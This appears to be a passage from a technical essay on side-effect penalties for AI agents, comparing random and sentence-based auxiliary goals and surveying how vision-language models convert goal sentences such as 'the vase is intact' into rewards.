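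Krakovna and colleagues also argue against AUP's practice of comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP with a long enough lookahead penalizes opening the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so AUP gives the agent no reason to prevent it. An agent trying to protect later tasks would close the door.

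### Where random goals put their weight

In Turner's game, uniformly random goals suit a designer who has no idea what people want. Every state then has the same average reward, and the assistant does best by keeping as much attainable as possible. Real designers know more, for instance that people are more likely to want a vase whole than to want its pieces in one particular arrangement.

With random goals, the amount of wasted weight depends on which states the designer counts as distinct. Suppose a vase can stand on any of 100 squares, and the agent can break it and put each of its three pieces on any square. There are then 100 states with a whole vase and a million with a broken one. If every state has equal weight, as in the future-task model, only about one ten-thousandth of the weight falls on goals that need a whole vase, and the agent loses almost nothing by breaking it. If the agent's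 representation records only that the vase is broken, and not where the pieces are, there is just one broken state, and the share of weight on goals that need a whole vase rises to 99 per cent.

Outside grid worlds, two states can differ in the position of every air molecule, so a detailed representation would give almost no weight to anything people care about. Krakovna argued on AXRP that the representation should be as coarse as possible while capturing the differences that matter to people. It might need to distinguish green vases from red ones, but not one arrangement of molecules from another. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from the tasks people gave it, and that designers could then combine those features into auxiliary goals. She thought that with a good representation, designers might not need to weight the goals by their importance to people.

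Sentences can also give such a coarse description. "The vase is intact" groups together every state with a whole vase, wherever the dust and air molecules are. This grouping is probably the best reason to think that goals in human terms make better use of their weight in the penalty. It works even if the sentences don't express anyone's values precisely, as long as they draw distinctions people care about.

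Penalties using random goals prevented several harms in small worlds, and Turner considers existing penalties reasonably insensitive to the exact probabilities of the candidate goals. That seems plausible for large losses of ability, which a penalty would register under many weightings of the goals. The choice of goals should matter most for harms that are serious for people but leave most of the agent's abilities unchanged.

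Sentences have a weakness of their own, because the candidates in Turner's game are complete reward functions, whereas "the vase is intact" is at most one part of what people want. Krakovna and colleagues argue that complex tasks often break down into simple ones: an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that needs both. This fails when goals compete for the same supplies. Suppose there are two tins of paint, and the fence and the shed each need one. An agent that spills a tin can still paint the fence, and it can still paint the shed, so neither goal loses any attainable utility. But it can no longer paint both. For two reward functions $A$ and $B$,

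$$V^*_{A+B}(s)\le V^*_A(s)+V^*_B(s),$$

so the left-hand side can fall while both terms on the right stay the same. A list of text goals would therefore also need sentences about combinations, or about the supplies themselves.

### Whether a penalty should depend on values

Side-effect penalties were appealing partly because they seemed to need no knowledge of human values. Such a value-agnostic penalty would limit the damage an agent did even if designers specified the task badly. A penalty based on a learned account of human concerns is a less independent safeguard. For example, if the same pretrained model supplies both the task reward and the auxiliary goals, one blind spot in the model can affect both.

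Evan Hubinger (2019) argues in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that a penalty would have to cover essentially everything people might care about to turn a flawed training objective into a safe one. A designer who could manage that would have little need for a separate penalty.

Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. She gave an example from Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special in some way. The physical event is much the same whether or not the water was special, so a penalty requires some information about human preferences to treat the two cases differently.

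She was uncertain whether putting preferences into a penalty would be any easier than learning human values in general. A separate term for low impact might make the reward function easier to interpret. She also saw a danger that designers who trusted a penalty that seemed to work might leave out other safeguards.

Choosing text goals may require less knowledge of human values than this debate suggests. If the auxiliary goal is "the vase is broken", the agent gets a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is in pieces. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the vase now has a Q-value of 99. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 98.01, because the agent can still break the vase at the next step. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore only 0.99 on this goal, compared with 99 on "the vase is intact".

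A designer could therefore list both sentences without indicating which one people prefer. Nearly all of the penalty would come from whichever condition the agent cannot restore. This is easier than full value learning because the designer has to know which differences matter to people but does not have to rank the outcomes. However, the penalty still has no fallback for anything the designer failed to mention.

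### Concerns missing from the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which a robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In the model, people want more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point raising one means lowering another.

If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute provably ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts towards its objective.

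Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at the best balance, 5 for each, for a total of 20. The designers then tell the recommender to maximize revenue and add a penalty that perfectly holds some of the other attributes at 5. The final values are as follows.

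| Attributes the penalty protects | Revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Diversity | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| Diversity and engagement | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Diversity, engagement and well-being | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Each addition to the list helps, but an attribute left off the list still falls to zero. In the third row, community well-being ends up as low as it would with no penalty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot can keep every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in its objective is a real gain for people. This is a formal argument for side-effect penalties, but it requires the penalty to protect the unmentioned attributes. They expect such protection to be hard to achieve reliably when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Using random goals is at least an attempt to provide it, whereas a list of sentences protects an unmentioned attribute only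 if damage to it also affects something on the list.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete objective can leave people arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction has to make the world either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute has to be able to fall low enough. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although incomplete objectives can clearly cause harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that people end up worse off than they are now. If the world starts far from ideal and the neglected attribute cannot fall very far, they may even gain.

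Neth proposes a different condition. If some unmentioned attribute is currently above its minimum, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one, then optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually make things worse than they are now. Breathable air in a home plausibly meets this condition, and few people would think to write a sentence about it.

These results describe the outcome of unlimited optimization. A robot that crosses a room and stops will not use up the air, so the results are more relevant to capable agents with open-ended tasks. For such agents, one response is to revise the list as problems appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reach the best possible state by repeatedly updating the objective, provided that the robot leaves unmentioned attributes alone and people always know which attributes matter most and least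 at the margin. Neth replies that people who could measure all of this would hardly need a simplified objective. Adding a sentence to the list after an accident takes little effort, but it comes too late if the damage was irreversible.

Another response is to write a very long list, perhaps with some random or learned goals mixed in to register harms that nobody anticipated.

### Concerns lost in a long list

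Averaging over 30 goals already cut the penalty for breaking the vase to a thirtieth of its size, and a longer list weakens it further. With 100 goals, only one of which concerns the vase, the penalty falls from 99 to 0.99.

Designers could multiply $\lambda$ by 100 to compensate, but this would also multiply the penalty for ordinary movement. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step that the agent can immediately reverse changes the Q-value of any one goal by at most 0.99. If a step changed the Q-values of all 100 goals by that amount, it would incur the same penalty as smashing the vase. Q-values for goals about objects should usually change much less than this when the agent only walks past them, but small changes across a long list still add up.

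Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what the goals represent. In Turner's game, exactly one candidate will turn out to be the true objective, so a candidate with a one-in-a-hundred chance should contribute a hundredth of its loss. A household's list describes things the family wants all at once, such as an intact vase, a clean carpet and a living cat. A broken vase is no less of a loss because the family also owns a carpet, so it makes more sense to add these losses than to average them.

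However, adding up the losses has the same effect as raising $\lambda$, so it does not solve the problem of small changes. Counting only the goal that changes most would solve it. The penalty would then be 99 for the vase and at most 0.99 for the reversible step, no matter how long the list is. But a single false alarm could block a harmless action. If each of 100 goals independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly showing a large change, at least one will do so 63 per cent of the time.

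A compromise is to measure how unevenly an action affects the goals, using the standard deviation of the changes in attainable utility. Hubinger suggests this measure for a different purpose, to check whether an optimization procedure favours some values over others. The standard deviation is about 9.85 for the broken vase, roughly ten times the average change, and zero for a step that changes every goal equally. It would also be zero for a disaster that ruined every goal equally, so a penalty would have to combine the standard deviation with the average.

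Overlapping sentences help too. Breaking a vase would affect "the vase is intact", "nothing in the room is broken" and "the floor is free of sharp pieces". If it affected ten goals out of 100 equally strongly, a tenth of the penalty would remain, instead of the hundredth that would remain if it affected only one. But this gives extra weight to whatever the writer finds easy to rephrase, which may not be what matters most.

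### The agent's ability and people's ability

Describing goals in human terms does not resolve Filan's objection that AUP measures what the robot can do rather than what people can do. Suppose a robot takes the only key to a workshop off its hook and walks away with it. For the goal "the key is on its hook", taking the key incurs a penalty of less than 1, because the robot could hang it up again at the next step. Each further step away adds less than 1, whereas breaking a vase incurs a penalty of 99. Yet the missing key may keep everyone else out of the workshop all day.

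Rewording the goal as "The residents can enter the workshop" describes the concern better but does not fix this, because a robot holding the key can make that sentence true whenever it chooses. Its attainable utility for this goal therefore hardly changes, even if it never gives the key back.

AUP can also make the opposite error. If the robot hands the key to the owner, who then locks the robot out of the workshop, people lose nothing, but AUP penalizes the robot for returning the key because the robot loses attainable utility for every goal that requires being in the workshop.

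Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this directly by rewarding the agent according to how well others can do. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an additional reward proportional to

$$\alpha\sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

where each $V$ is a possible account of how well someone else will do from that state, $P(V)$ is its probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much the agent cares about others.

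One test of the idea used a grid world where two agents each have to build a box and need the same key to enter the factory. In a version where both agents act at once, the first agent also receives $\alpha$ times the second agent's reward. When $\alpha$ is zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second agent can't build its box and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, to −33, so the first agent returns it once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.011. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

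This approach also requires designers to decide how to combine different people's interests. In another of their examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next of several agents. If the reward depends on the average outcome, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it depends on the worst outcome, the agent leaves the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest walk. If the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains none for improvements, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the others.

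To use this method, designers need to know what other people want and what they can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to estimate either realistically, or how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales. Sentences could supply some of the information about what people want. Estimating what people can do would require a separate model of their abilities, since a robot may easily reach a shelf that the person who needs something from it cannot.

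## How a sentence becomes a reward

Each sentence needs a reward before it can serve as an auxiliary goal. Since 2022, researchers have built such rewards in several ways, nearly always to teach an agent something it hasn't done yet, such as kneeling or opening a drawer. "The vase is intact" differs from these goals because it is already true when the agent starts. Some of the methods suit such goals after small changes, but at least one can give the agent more reward for a broken vase than for an intact one.

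### One sentence and one picture

The simplest reward is the similarity score between the sentence and a camera image of the current state. If $g$ is the embedding of the goal sentence and $s$ the embedding of the image, both rescaled to length 1, then

$$R(s) = s \cdot g.$$

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot in eight poses. A single rater watched 100 episodes for each pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of episodes, and it never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers suspected that the robot's round feet made standing on one leg impossible. They attributed the poorer results for hands on hips and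 crossed arms to CLIP, which apparently could not distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. CLIP might also fail to distinguish a chipped vase from a whole one.

The robot's success depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original graphics, the robot knelt successfully in 36 per cent of episodes. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 per cent.

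Model size mattered too. Of four versions of CLIP, only the largest taught the robot to kneel, and the other three had a success rate of zero. Yet the quality of the scores improved smoothly with size. Rocamonde and colleagues measured it with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. For rewards that depend only on the state reached, it is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

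where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards. The distance is 0 when they agree perfectly and about 0.71 when they are unrelated. A gradual fall in this distance ended in a sudden jump from failure to success, so it is hard to predict from scoring accuracy alone when a reward will be good enough.

A more basic fault is that the score also depends on details the sentence doesn't mention. In the vase example, suppose each embedding has three numbers, and the third reflects whether the curtains are drawn. The sentence "an intact vase" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the rescaled picture of the whole vase is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the score is 0.96 as before. The broken vase, at (1, 0, 0), scores 0.80. Drawing the curtains while the vase is whole changes the picture's embedding to (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and lowers the score to 0.77. An agent that jammed the curtains shut would therefore lose more attainable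 utility for "an intact vase" than one that smashed the vase.

### Adding a second sentence

To remove such irrelevant variation, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularization. It adds a neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot" alongside "a humanoid robot kneeling". If $b$ is the embedding of the neutral description, the method draws a straight line $L$ through $b$ and $g$ and moves the image embedding towards the nearest point on that line, $\text{proj}_L(s)$:

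$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \big\rVert^2.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the embedding moves. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the plain similarity score. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line matters, and the formula becomes

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)^2\lVert g-b\rVert^2,$$

where $t$ is 0 at the neutral description and 1 at the goal.

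The results for the eight poses did not use this correction. In a separate comparison on kneeling, the correction brought the scores closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models. It also helped in MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must climb a hill. With realistic textures and strong regularization, the reward rose along the slope much as the hill did, and agents reached the top every time. Without the textures, they could not learn the task.

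"A broken vase" is a more useful second sentence than the neutral "a vase", which fits a broken vase about as well as a whole one. With "a broken vase", the line runs along the difference between broken and whole. If that sentence's embedding is (1, 0, 0), full regularization gives 0.97 for the whole vase and 0.99 for the whole vase with the curtains drawn, so drawing the curtains is no longer scored like damage.

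The broken vase still scores 0.80. At $t = 0$ the formula returns the similarity between the two sentences, and sentences that share most of their words probably have similar embeddings. Regularization therefore removes the distraction but not the high score for failure, and that high score keeps the scaled penalty small.

Another approach compares changes. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, let a user show a robot one picture of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a direction of change, which they compared with the change from the robot's first camera image to its current one. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of this reward for text as a dot product:

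$$R(s) = (s - s_0)\cdot(g - b).$$

Here $s_0$ is the embedding of the first image, and $b$ comes from a sentence that inverts the instruction, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave".

Early evidence for text goals was poor. In a simulated kitchen, Cui and colleagues ranked saved camera frames by the cosine between the two changes, then checked how many of the top 25 showed a finished task. With CLIP, 90.8 per cent did when the goal was a picture from the same kitchen, and 60.7 per cent did when it was a picture from the internet. With text goals, only 9.8 per cent did, less than the 11.4 per cent expected from picking frames at random. The scores were also sensitive to the robot's arm covering an object, and the method suited only tasks with an obvious visual change.

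Adeniji and colleagues found text-based scores too noisy to train a robot arm on its final task, even when the scores were computed on expert demonstrations. They used the scores only for pretraining, where each episode had a different instruction and the same frozen model scored every episode. Most of their experiments used R3M, a model trained on first-person videos, instead of CLIP. They also tried snippets of Shakespeare as instructions. These worked about as well as relevant instructions when the agent had no separate bonus for exploring, but relevant instructions were clearly better once the bonus was added. A test of text goals in a side-effect penalty should include a similar control, because random goals already prevent some harms and the meaning of the sentences may contribute less than it seems.

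Expanding the dot product shows what it does for the vase:

$$R(s) = (s\cdot g - s\cdot b) - (s_0\cdot g - s_0\cdot b).$$

The second bracket is the same in every state, so it cancels in the averaged form of AUP, leaving the score for "an intact vase" minus the score for "a broken vase". This difference is 0.36 when the vase is whole and −0.20 when it is broken, a gap of 0.56 per step, compared with 0.16 for the plain score.

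In the scaled form, subtracting the first image makes the reward zero at every step if the vase starts whole and stays whole, because $s - s_0$ is zero. A list of such goals can have a total attainable utility near zero under the no-op, in which case AUP divides by a number close to zero. The cosine version has a worse problem. A change of zero has no direction, so the score is undefined when the scene is exactly as the agent found it, which is the normal case for a goal about preserving something.

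### A yes-or-no reward

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, converted CLIP's scores into a reward of 1 or 0. They compared the image with the goal sentence and with a set of other sentences, then turned the similarity scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p(s) = \frac{\exp(s\cdot g/\tau)}{\sum_{g'}\exp(s\cdot g'/\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over the goal and its competitors. A smaller temperature $\tau$ makes the formula favour the best match more strongly. The reward is 1 if $p(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. The competing sentences came from the agent's other tasks, and Baumli and colleagues kept them fixed during training so that the same image would always earn the same reward.

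The method was tested in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent had to find, lift or move named objects, and on an emulated Android phone where it had to open named apps. The agents trained only on the CLIP reward. As that reward rose, so did their true reward on held-out goals, though a gap remained. Larger models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. On the phone, describing the successful screen ("Screenshot of Gmail on Android") worked better than giving an instruction ("Open the Gmail app"). This suits side-effect goals, which are usually written as descriptions.

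For the vase, the natural sentence to compare against is "a broken vase". With two sentences, $p$ depends on the difference between their scores, which is the same quantity that remains in the dot product. At a temperature of 0.1, $p$ is 0.97 for the whole vase and 0.12 for the broken one. A threshold of 0.5 turns these into 1 and 0, so the gap in Q-values returns to 99.

| Reward for "an intact vase" | Vase whole | Vase whole, curtains drawn | Vase broken |
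|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Goal-baseline regularization, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Dot product of changes | 0 | −0.07 | −0.56 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Baumli and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the reward reached 1, which makes sense when the goal is to find a toy. If the goal is to keep a vase whole, the episode would end on its first step, before the agent could break anything, so the method would have to change to let the reward continue.

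The sentences that a goal is compared against also need to be chosen carefully. Tasks such as opening Gmail and opening a calculator exclude each other, at least on one screen, but a household's goals can all be true together. If "the vase is intact" were compared with nine other true sentences that fit the scene equally well, each would get a share of 0.1 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. Each goal therefore needs to be compared with its own opposite rather than with the other goals on the list.

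### Comparing captions with goals

A reward can also compare text with text. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called ELLM, in which a language model suggests goals and the agent earns reward for achieving them. After each action, a captioner describes what just happened. A text encoder then embeds the caption as $c$ and the goal as $g$, and the reward is

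$$R = \begin{cases}\text{sim}(c,g) & \text{if } \text{sim}(c,g) > T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ prevents the agent from earning a reward for loosely related captions. When several goals are suggested, the agent receives the highest of their scores, and it can earn each goal's reward only once per episode.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The language model received a description of the scene and a list of verbs, and 64.9 per cent of its suggestions were sensible and achievable. The agent learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per episode. An agent with exact rewards for valid goals unlocked about nine, and agents that only looked for novelty averaged fewer than three.

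Most of these tests used perfect captions from the game itself. When the researchers trained a captioner on about 1,750 human and synthetic labels, it rarely missed an achievement but often reported one that hadn't happened. Performance fell but stayed fairly good. Occasional wrong rewards are tolerable during exploration because later training can correct the agent. A side-effect penalty relies more directly on the score, so a false report that a broken vase is whole would hide the damage.

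For the vase goal, the captioner should describe the scene rather than the latest action. A scene caption such as "a vase stands on the table" is close to the goal, while "the robot walks past a table" omits the vase. If a scene caption happens to omit the vase too, it will probably fall below the threshold and get a reward of zero, as if the vase were broken. AUP also needs a separate score for each goal, because if the reward were the highest score across goals, a clean carpet could keep it high after the vase was gone.

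In a second test, in which a simulated robot tidied misplaced household objects, Du and colleagues asked the language model directly whether each object belonged in each place, without embedding the goal. They accepted a placement if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No". Depending on the room, the model correctly rejected 88 to 94 per cent of the wrong placements but accepted only 50 to 88 per cent of the right ones. Later methods also use a model's direct judgements, but of images and videos.

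### Asking a generative model

A generative vision-language model takes images and text and writes text in reply. *TOPReward* (2026) gives such a model a robot's video and an instruction, asks whether the robot has completed the instruction, and reads off the probability that the reply is "True":

$$R = \log P(\text{“True”} \mid \text{video}, \text{goal}).$$

This avoids asking the model to write a number. Scores written as text may cluster at a few coarse levels, as *ProcVLM* (2026) notes in comparing robot reward models.

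For the vase, the question could be "Is the vase intact?" If the probability of "True" is 0.99 before the break and 0.01 after it, the logarithm falls from about −0.01 to −4.6. The averaged form of AUP can use these logarithms as rewards. In the scaled form, negative rewards make the scale term negative, so the penalty changes sign and rewards the agent for causing damage. Using the probability itself avoids this and gives a gap in Q-values of about 97.

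Other methods have the model give a numerical rating. *RoboReward* (2026) compares how accurately 22 models rate the outcomes of robot videos on a scale from 1 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this task had an average error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.902 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one group of videos, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.495 and the fine-tuned model 0.890. An overall average is therefore a weak guide to how well a model will judge a particular household's goals.

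These ratings also came at the end of an episode, whereas a Q-value adds up rewards from every step. To use them in AUP, designers would have to ask the question about each state and rescale the answers from 1–5 to 0–1.

### Rewards from embeddings in 2026

Untuned models still give rough scores. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these scores as prior knowledge about meaning rather than calibrated measures of progress. They note that the scores often need normalizing, a threshold or careful wording before an agent can learn from them.

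Similarity scores remain attractive because they are fast. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use a small version of CLIP and subtract part of the similarity to the first image, which encourages the agent to leave its starting situation:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,(s\cdot g) - 0.3\,(s\cdot s_0).$$

They tested whether this score rises as a robot completes a task. Their benchmark has six episodes from five tasks, with frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between successive frames, or 72 per cent. Scores from the best captioning methods rose in 12, but CLIP was much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame compared with about 2 seconds for captioning.

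The score also rose between the first and last frames of all six episodes, but this is less impressive because any change from the first image raises the second part of the formula, regardless of the sentence. The score rose at every step in only two of the episodes.

Fine manipulation was hardest. In one task, the robot inserts a peg about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, small enough to fit inside one of the 32-pixel squares that the model divides an image into. A crack in a vase across the room could be even smaller.

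Wording also mattered here. When the goal was an instruction, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", captioning models repeated its language even before the robot had moved, so the researchers described end states instead. One of their prompts let the captioner answer "No actions completed" when unsure, and the captioner gave that answer for every frame.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues added their score to a hand-written reward in robot training, and their agents learned faster than with that reward alone. So the score can help an agent that already has a good reward, but a text goal in AUP would have to rely on the score by itself.

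The first-image term is also wrong for goals that involve preserving something. In the vase example, the whole vase scores $0.7 \times 0.96 - 0.3 = 0.372$ at the start, and the broken vase scores $0.7 \times 0.80 - 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.380$. Breaking the vase makes the sentence fit less well, but it also makes the scene look less like the first image, and the second effect is slightly larger. An auxiliary goal with this reward would favour the broken vase.

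Another line of work improves the encoder itself. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, keep the plain similarity score but adjust a small part of the image encoder while the agent learns. They use facts about the environment instead of labels. For example, a pole that leans 15 degrees to the left should score the same as one that leans 15 degrees to the right. One of their training objectives is to minimise

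$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{std}(R_{\text{alike}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{std}(R_{\text{different}}),$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. The first term makes scores similar for views that should count as equivalent, and the second spreads them out for views that should not.

The EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four test environments. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, it fell from 0.43 to 0.28, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.63 to 0.85. Without labels, the method matched agents that learned from 670 to 13,500 human comparisons, depending on the environment.

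Koussios and colleagues achieved these gains after first training the encoder on the true rewards until it could partly solve each task, and they found that their method cannot correct a model whose representation of the scene is fundamentally wrong. For the vase, the equivalent views could show it whole under different lighting or with the curtains open and closed, and the contrasting views could show it whole and broken. Their second objective makes rewards change in proportion to the distance between states. That would suit a vase poorly, because moving it one centimetre can push it off a table.

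### Describing before judging

The strongest recent results come from generative models that do not judge the video straight away. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, found that models asked directly for a progress score often score a robot's failed attempts as successes. In one case, they showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded any difference between successive frames, so the program measured motion rather than progress.

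Their method, published in November 2026, separates description from assessment. With $o$ as the video and $l$ as the instruction, the reward is

$$R = A\big(l, D(o)\big).$$

The describer $D$ writes an account of the video without knowing the instruction. The assessor $A$ then writes down what success would look like and scores each moment of the account against that criterion, from 0 to 1. Because the describer may otherwise leave out something important, a separate step gives it a mixed list of relevant and irrelevant objects.

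Memmel and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, on a scale where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. On their own benchmark of 54 videos, the method scored 0.67 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.44 when they asked the same model directly. The best model fine-tuned on robot data scored 0.56. With GPT-6 Astra, the method beat every competing method on three benchmarks.

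The list of objects was essential. On one of the other benchmarks, direct questioning scored 0.486. Separating description from assessment lowered the score to 0.457, even with a written criterion for success, because the descriptions omitted or confused the relevant objects. Adding the list raised the score to 0.626.

The scores also worked as a reward on a real robot. An arm that was supposed to put fruit in a bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10 per cent of the time. After about 90 minutes of learning from the new scores, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward's scores it reached 5 per cent, but that comparison used a smaller model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

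This approach fits side-effect goals well. The criterion for "the vase is intact" could be "the vase stands in one piece, with no cracks or missing parts". For a list of goals, designers could collect the objects from all the sentences, have the describer describe the video once, and assess the description separately for each goal. The describer would receive a list showing that the vase matters, but not whether it should be intact.

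Memmel and colleagues report that this approach has a high cost and responds slowly, and that language is poor at expressing exact distances and positions. To save time, they usually describe only a few frames, for example eight, and fill in the scores between them. If the vase breaks between two of these frames, the reward declines gradually instead of dropping at once, which makes it harder to tell which action broke the vase. The score for a moment also depends on the rest of the video, whereas the Q-value formula assumes that it depends only on the current state.

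### Choosing a reward for a long list

For a long list of auxiliary goals, the most practical starting point is probably to write a pair of opposite sentences for each goal, score them with embeddings, and convert the scores into the share $p$. This keeps every reward between 0 and 1, as the scaled form of AUP requires, and cancels much of what the two sentences have in common. The threshold is optional. Without it, the vase example still has a gap in Q-values of about 85, and a chipped vase could receive a score in between.

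A pair also provides two goals. If $p$ is the reward for "an intact vase", then $1-p$ is the reward for "a broken vase", so designers who list both goals to avoid ranking them don't need to do any extra scoring.

Speed matters because estimating attainable utility requires many scores. In SafeLife, the agent took a million steps to learn the values of a single auxiliary goal. Scoring a million frames on one processor takes about 83 minutes at 5 milliseconds per frame, but 23 days at 2 seconds per frame. With embeddings, adding goals increases this time only slightly, because the encoder processes each image once and each extra sentence needs only another dot product. A generative model that answers a separate question about each of 30 goals would need nearly two years at 2 seconds per question, though designers could spread the work over many processors.

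Paired sentences fail when the camera doesn't show the relevant fact. If the robot turns away from the vase, neither sentence fits the picture, and $p$ may land on either side of the threshold for reasons unrelated to the vase. Fixed cameras would help, and so would a model that can decline to answer. The survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues lists this among the abilities benchmarks should test. Some goals, such as "The off-switch works", never appear clearly in a single image, and a generative model with access to video or other records has a better chance of judging them.

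The survey also suggests using a small model to score a robot's every step and a larger one at important transitions or when the small model is uncertain. In a side-effect penalty, the paired sentences could supply the routine scores, and a generative model could check the frames where $p$ changes sharply or stays close to one half. This would catch a vase that has just left the camera's view, but not a crack too small to change $p$.

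## How far pretrained models capture what people care about

A text goal can only protect something if the scoring model has learned about it, and "the model has learned what people care about" can mean three things. The encoding claim is that the model's internal numbers differ between situations that people would judge differently, such as a toddler beside a closed stair gate and one beside an open gate. The meaning claim is that a short sentence, such as "the toddler is safe", picks out that difference rather than, for example, pictures of smiling toddlers. The span claim is that a list of such sentences covers most of what people care about. There is good evidence for the encoding claim, mixed evidence for the meaning claim and very little for the span claim.

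### Wellbeing in text embeddings

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether language models pick up a notion of wellbeing without being specifically trained to. They used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums (example from an earlier report on the same work, Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023).

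The researchers turned each scenario into an embedding and found the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. They scored each scenario by its position along that direction. They used the labelled training pairs only to decide which end was pleasant and where to put the threshold. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this method identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9 per cent of test pairs, where guessing would get about 50 per cent. BERT-large, an older language model fine-tuned on the whole training set, reached 74.6 per cent.

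This is a strong result for one unsupervised direction, but the dataset helped because its makers built it to isolate pleasantness, which made pleasantness a likely source of variation. Embeddings of a household robot's surroundings would probably vary most with the room or the time of day. The 73.9 per cent also comes from one of the better pairings of model and input phrasing, out of fourteen models and five phrasings. The earlier report found that phrasing had a substantial effect, and that the same phrasing could help one model and hurt another.

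Accuracy rose to 81.84 per cent with 300 principal components, so the embeddings hold more information about pleasantness than one direction captures. But the researchers needed labelled pairs to weight those components. A text goal has none, because its direction comes from the sentence's own embedding. The experiment did not test whether the embedding of "a pleasant situation" points the right way. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 reached 88 per cent on ETHICS through prompting alone, which is better evidence on that point.

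*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the dataset, evaluates a model only on whether it ranks scenarios as people do, but AUP also depends on the size of the differences. A model that scored eating a sour apple 0.50 and eating a laundry detergent capsule 0.49 would rank that pair correctly, but a penalty based on those scores would hardly deter an agent from poisoning someone.

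### What makes objects similar

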